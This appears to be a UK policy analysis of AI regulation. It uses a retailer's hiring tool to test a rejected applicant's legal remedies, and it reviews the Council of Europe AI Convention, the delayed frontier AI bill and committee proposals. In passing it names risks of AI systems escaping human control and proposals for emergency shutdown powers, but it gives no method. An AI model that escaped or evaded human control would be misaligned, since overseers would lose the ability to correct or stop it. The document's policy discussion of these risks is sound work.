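Suppose a private retailer buys an AI tool to screen job applications. The tool gives one applicant a low score, a recruiter looks at the score, and the retailer rejects her. When the ICO audited developers and providers of such tools in 2024, it found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names.

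The applicant might not learn of the tool, although data protection law requires the retailer to tell applicants why it collects their data, and a careful employer would mention the tool in its privacy notice. The extra safeguards for solely automated decisions would not help her if the recruiter genuinely considered her application. The JCHR's demand for a clearer test of human involvement matters because the retailer has an incentive to describe a quick glance at a score as a human decision.

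A private employer has no general duty to tell a rejected applicant why it turned her down. She could ask for a copy of her personal data, which should normally include her score, but she could learn little from it about how it was produced. She would also need some reason to ask. Until 2014, equality law let people in her position send an employer a formal questionnaire, and tribunals could draw conclusions from evasive answers. Parliament abolished the procedure, though she can still ask questions informally.

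Discrimination law is fairly favourable to her once she has evidence. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion test at lower rates than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that claimants alleging indirect discrimination did not have to explain why the rates differed. She would therefore not need to show how an opaque AI model works, only that it put people like her at a disadvantage. The retailer could still defend the tool as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim.

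Her difficulty would be getting the figures. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a case brought by a postman whose employer had rejected him for a series of other jobs, the Supreme Court confirmed that a claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. Only then does the employer have to disprove it. With only her own rejection email, she would have no pass rates to compare. A tribunal can order the retailer to disclose documents, but she would first need enough of a case to start a claim.

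The applicant probably could not bring a discrimination claim against the developer. The Equality Act makes the retailer liable for how it selects staff, and covers outsiders mainly when they act as its agent, or knowingly help it or induce it to discriminate. An ordinary software supplier will often fall outside those rules. The retailer might recover its losses from the developer, but only if their contract allows it. The ICO can investigate a developer that handles applicants' data, as its audits showed, but that would not compensate her for losing the job. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists liability and redress among the gaps in AI law.

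Whether any of this would breach the Convention depends first on the UK's private-sector declaration. If the UK promised to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies in full, the information duties in Article 14 would cover the retailer's decision. A hiring tool that may discriminate can plausibly "significantly affect" human rights, so the UK would probably be in breach because applicants have no reliable way to learn of the tool or understand its role. The missing statistics would be part of the same failure. Losing the case on its merits would not be a breach, since the treaty guarantees a remedy for violations, not a favourable judgment.

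If the retailer must compensate her for unlawful discrimination, she has a remedy, and the Convention does not require that she also be able to sue the developer. Making developers pay compensation might be wise, but it would be a policy choice. The treaty would still affect the developer in one respect, because Article 14 requires documentation of systems like this one, and the developer may be the only party able to write parts of it.

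If the UK instead chose "other appropriate measures" for private companies, most of these failures would be poor policy rather than breaches of the Convention. Ministers could argue that equality law, data protection law and the ICO's audits address the risk. Their case would be weaker if the government did nothing despite repeated evidence that applicants could not use those laws. Before the treaty's adoption, the PACE committee regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally.

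If a local council bought the same tool and rejected the same applicant, ministers would have no such choice, because the Convention applies in full to public authorities. The council would also have to comply with the public sector equality duty and answer freedom of information requests, so she would have a better chance of finding out about the tool. But she would still have no specific right to know how the score influenced a human recruiter. The Convention therefore supports such a right most strongly in the public sector, while much of the JCHR's concern is about private developers.

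### Replies to the case for a Bill

Ministers mainly reply that the Convention leaves the choice of measures to them. That argument is weaker where no existing measure meets the Convention's requirements, though a new measure need not be a statute. David Leslie, a JCHR witness, helps to organise a project on assessing AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which supports the Convention (Joint Committee on Human Rights). The Council of Europe has adopted a non-binding method for such assessments, known as HUDERIA. The government could tell its departments to use HUDERIA without legislating, but private companies could ignore it. This would go some way towards meeting Article 16 in the public sector.

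Cost to business is a stronger objection to some of the committee's proposals than to others. In February 2026 the government told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary" but without stifling innovation or making the UK less competitive (Hansard). Prior approval could delay the release of every high-risk product, and the delay would be harder on small companies than on large ones. Telling applicants that software scored them would cost an employer much less. The committee tried to limit the burden by proposing lighter duties for low-risk systems. The Convention does not require prior approval, which is probably the most expensive part of the committee's plan, so cost is a weak reason for refusing the duties that the treaty does contain.

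Another reply is that Parliament could amend existing Acts, as Switzerland plans to do. To help the rejected applicant, it could extend the data protection safeguards to decisions that AI substantially informed, and bring back the equality questionnaire with questions about software. These changes would be quicker to draft than a new regime, and judges and employers already know the Acts. The JCHR also wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions. However, data protection law could not easily include a duty to assess effects on every human right, or bind a developer that never handles an applicant's data. Amendments spread over several Acts might also make the law harder to navigate, which was one of the committee's complaints. Amending Acts still requires new legislation, so this argument counts against the JCHR's design but gives little support to ministers who want to rely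 on existing law.

The government's reply to the JCHR, due on 14 November, is still outstanding. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed international guardrails to keep advanced systems under human control. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), did not mention the JCHR's report, the Convention or an AI Bill.

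## The delayed frontier AI bill

The government has had plans for a frontier AI bill since 2024, but it would be much narrower than the bill the JCHR wants. It would regulate the few companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. Ministers have never introduced it, and in December 2026 the business secretary publicly argued against passing such a law.

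### Missed dates

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but its list of about 40 bills for the session, published the same day, did not include one on AI. Mahmood signed the Convention seven weeks later. Law Gazette's article on the signing also reported the plan for "highly-targeted legislation", but as a separate matter. The Ministry of Justice said it expected parts of another law, the Online Safety Act, to deal better with biased data after ratification, but did not say whether it would amend the Act.

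Most of what we know about the frontier bill's contents comes from ministers' remarks. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the bill would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, a body at arm's length from ministers. He expected to legislate within the following year.

By February 2025 ministers had postponed the bill, and press reports attributed the delay to a wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June, Kyle was planning a more comprehensive bill for the next session, which would also cover the dispute over AI companies' use of copyright material. *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* (Hersey, 2025) reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's September estimate that a draft could appear by April or May 2026 if ministers began consulting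 in late October. Ministers had not yet launched that consultation when the estimate was made.

On 8 January 2026, a speaker in the Lords complained that the session was nearly over and the promised rules had not appeared (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker objected partly on commercial grounds, because companies had to prepare for heavy regulation without knowing whether it would come. A new session began later in 2026, but the government has still not introduced the bill.

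### The Burnham government's position

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but had published an article in The Times. He enclosed a copy, which he said set out the government's approach. In his reply, he neither promised a frontier AI bill nor ruled one out.

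At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan argued that the UK had already in effect banned superintelligence. Breese reported that Narayan said the UK lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers can lawfully train on material that they own or license, and those who copy without permission usually risk a civil claim, not prosecution. British copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped the training claim in its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

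In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. He compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports his case for building up expertise inside government. But the 1833 Act also gave the inspectors legal powers, including the right to enter factories, and the AI Security Institute has no equivalent power over developers. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, Narayan asked companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

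Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December, telling the BBC that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds's main fear was losing access to the most advanced models. Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems. Byrne disagreed, saying that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

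The fear has some basis, because the Institute's access depends on the developers' goodwill. Narayan told the Commons in October that the government had been working with the companies and the US government for several weeks "to retain access" to models before release. But the effort needed to keep that access is also a reason to want a legal right to it. The value of such a right depends largely on whether developers would accept British conditions or stay away.

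*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gives a little evidence on this. It cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law that could have caused its delays, and the rate was only modestly higher in the EU, which regulates AI much more heavily. But companies have more reason to put up with the EU's rules because it is a bigger market. The figures also cover public releases, whereas officials are worried about the Institute's access to models before release.

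### Changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While Reynolds was rejecting a frontier AI law, the government was already seeking some powers over AI through another bill. On 19 October ministers tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow.

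Smith, who opposes the clause, thinks it would reach much further. She argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. If her reading is right, ministers were seeking power over some frontier developers weeks before Reynolds warned against regulating them. The practical effect would depend heavily on the secondary legislation.

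In the Commons, *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed letting ministers take last-resort powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. In the Lords, Clement-Jones proposed a clause on the AI Security Institute's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers", according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. Both proposals resemble parts of the delayed frontier bill. But a cyber law that protects essential services would be an odd place for rules on rejected job applicants or benefit claimants.

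### What "Guardrails for growth" recommends

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed parliamentary case for frontier AI legislation, "Guardrails for growth", on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Developers do not have to give it new models before release, tell it about incidents, or act when its safety assessment differs from their own.

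Suppose the Institute finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks, but the developer disputes the finding and plans to release the model the next day. Officials can publish a warning or try to persuade the company, but the Institute cannot stop the release.

The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. The state has no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims and no mandatory incident reporting. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. The state also lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment, and has too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally. The committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, because a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that let others run it) cannot recall the copies. The remaining gaps are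 the lack of defined limits on acceptable risk, weak protection for whistleblowers, and inadequate liability and redress.

The committee made recommendations on each gap and suggested that a combination of five approaches might be needed: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework with protections and remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international co-operation. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. The international co-operation includes a proposed global convention on AI safety and security, separate from the Council of Europe's, which the committee hopes the UK can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

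Governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so a reply is due in mid-January 2027. Reynolds has already rejected compulsory testing before release, but that rejection does not cover the committee's other proposals. Mandatory incident reporting, for example, would not require a developer to delay a release.

### Comparing a frontier bill with the Convention's duties

The frontier bill could help the UK meet some of its duties under the Convention, although ministers have treated the two as separate. The table is based on a hypothetical bill with the contents Kyle described and the committee's main proposals for developers, but without the committee's broader digital rights framework.

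| Convention duty | What a frontier-only bill could add | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (Article 12) | Safety and security tests for the most powerful models | The reliability of simpler tools |
| Risk management (Article 16) | Assessment, monitoring and incident reporting by frontier developers | Most other systems, and how deployers use the models |
| Assessing the need for bans (Article 16) | A process for deciding whether to stop a dangerous model | Everyday uses such as inferring emotions at work |
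| Oversight (Article 26) | A statutory body to supervise frontier developers | Supervision of councils, employers and other deployers |
| Accountability (Article 9) | Developers answerable to a regulator | Compensation for individuals, unless the bill provides for it |
| Documentation (Article 14) | Developers' records about their models | Records of how an organisation used AI in a decision |
| Information, complaints, human review and notice (Articles 14 and 15) | Almost nothing | Nearly all the gaps in existing law |
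| Equality and privacy (Articles 10 and 11) | Little | Discrimination and misuse of personal data in everyday AI |

The bill might cover the wrong risks, because it would probably concentrate on cyber attacks, biological weapons and systems that escape human control. These risks overlap with the human rights risks in Article 16, since an AI-assisted attack on a hospital could threaten patients' right to life. But a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still rank job applicants unfairly.

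This matters more as companies build ordinary products on frontier models. If a retailer uses one to score applications, the developer would be within the bill's scope, but any discrimination might come from the retailer's instructions or criteria. The developer could not test every such use before release. Its documentation could help the retailer test its own system, but the bill would still need to require the developer to share the relevant information.

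Any controls in the bill on models that developers keep in-house may fall outside the Convention, which exempts research. Testing a model that is about to go on sale fits Article 16 better.

Giving the AI Security Institute a statutory footing would be a useful step towards the oversight that Article 26 requires. The Institute would also need a remit beyond security to check whether developers were complying with the human rights duties.

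### Ratifying with or without the bill

Passing the frontier bill would therefore not settle whether the UK could ratify the Convention. It would not help the benefit claimant whose payment a caseworker stopped, because her complaint does not depend on how powerful the software was. Ministers could cite the bill in their private-sector declaration, but it would cover too few companies to support a promise to apply the Convention fully to the private sector.

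The UK also does not need to wait for the bill before ratifying the Convention, which has no separate rules for the most powerful models. While it decides whether to make testing compulsory, it could cite the Institute's voluntary testing agreements as evidence that it is addressing the risks. If those agreements broke down, its case would be weaker and it might need to legislate later.

Reynolds's objection is also much weaker against the measures the Convention most clearly calls for. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) reports Reynolds's view that domestic legislation cannot slow the most advanced AI. That may be true, but Parliament can require a British council to tell a resident that software helped decide her case. It is hard to see why an American developer would withdraw a model because of such a requirement.

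### One bill or two

A single bill could cover an AI system from its development to its effects on people. For a hiring tool, it could require the developer to document its model, the retailer using the tool to assess it with that information, and both to co-operate when an applicant complains. Separate bills might define the same terms differently or leave each regulator expecting the other to act. Parliamentary time is also scarce, and a government that had passed one AI bill might be slow to introduce another. The JCHR proposes a combined approach, with rules for everyday systems and bans on the most dangerous ones.

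The bill's history is a warning against this. Kyle's plan for a more comprehensive bill added the copyright dispute to an already delayed project, and neither version has reached Parliament. The disagreements over frontier AI have since widened. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's proposed superintelligence ban, which the government rejected (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A combined bill could leave job applicants and benefit claimants waiting while ministers argued about superintelligence and access to American models.

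Separate bills would also suit the expertise involved, since testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has little in common with deciding whether a caseworker's review was genuine. Separate legislation looks better for ratification, because Parliament could close the gaps in notice, explanation and complaints without first settling how to regulate frontier developers. The two laws would still need to share definitions and give deployers access to developers' documentation. The strategy that Byrne's committee requested would be a sensible place to work this out.
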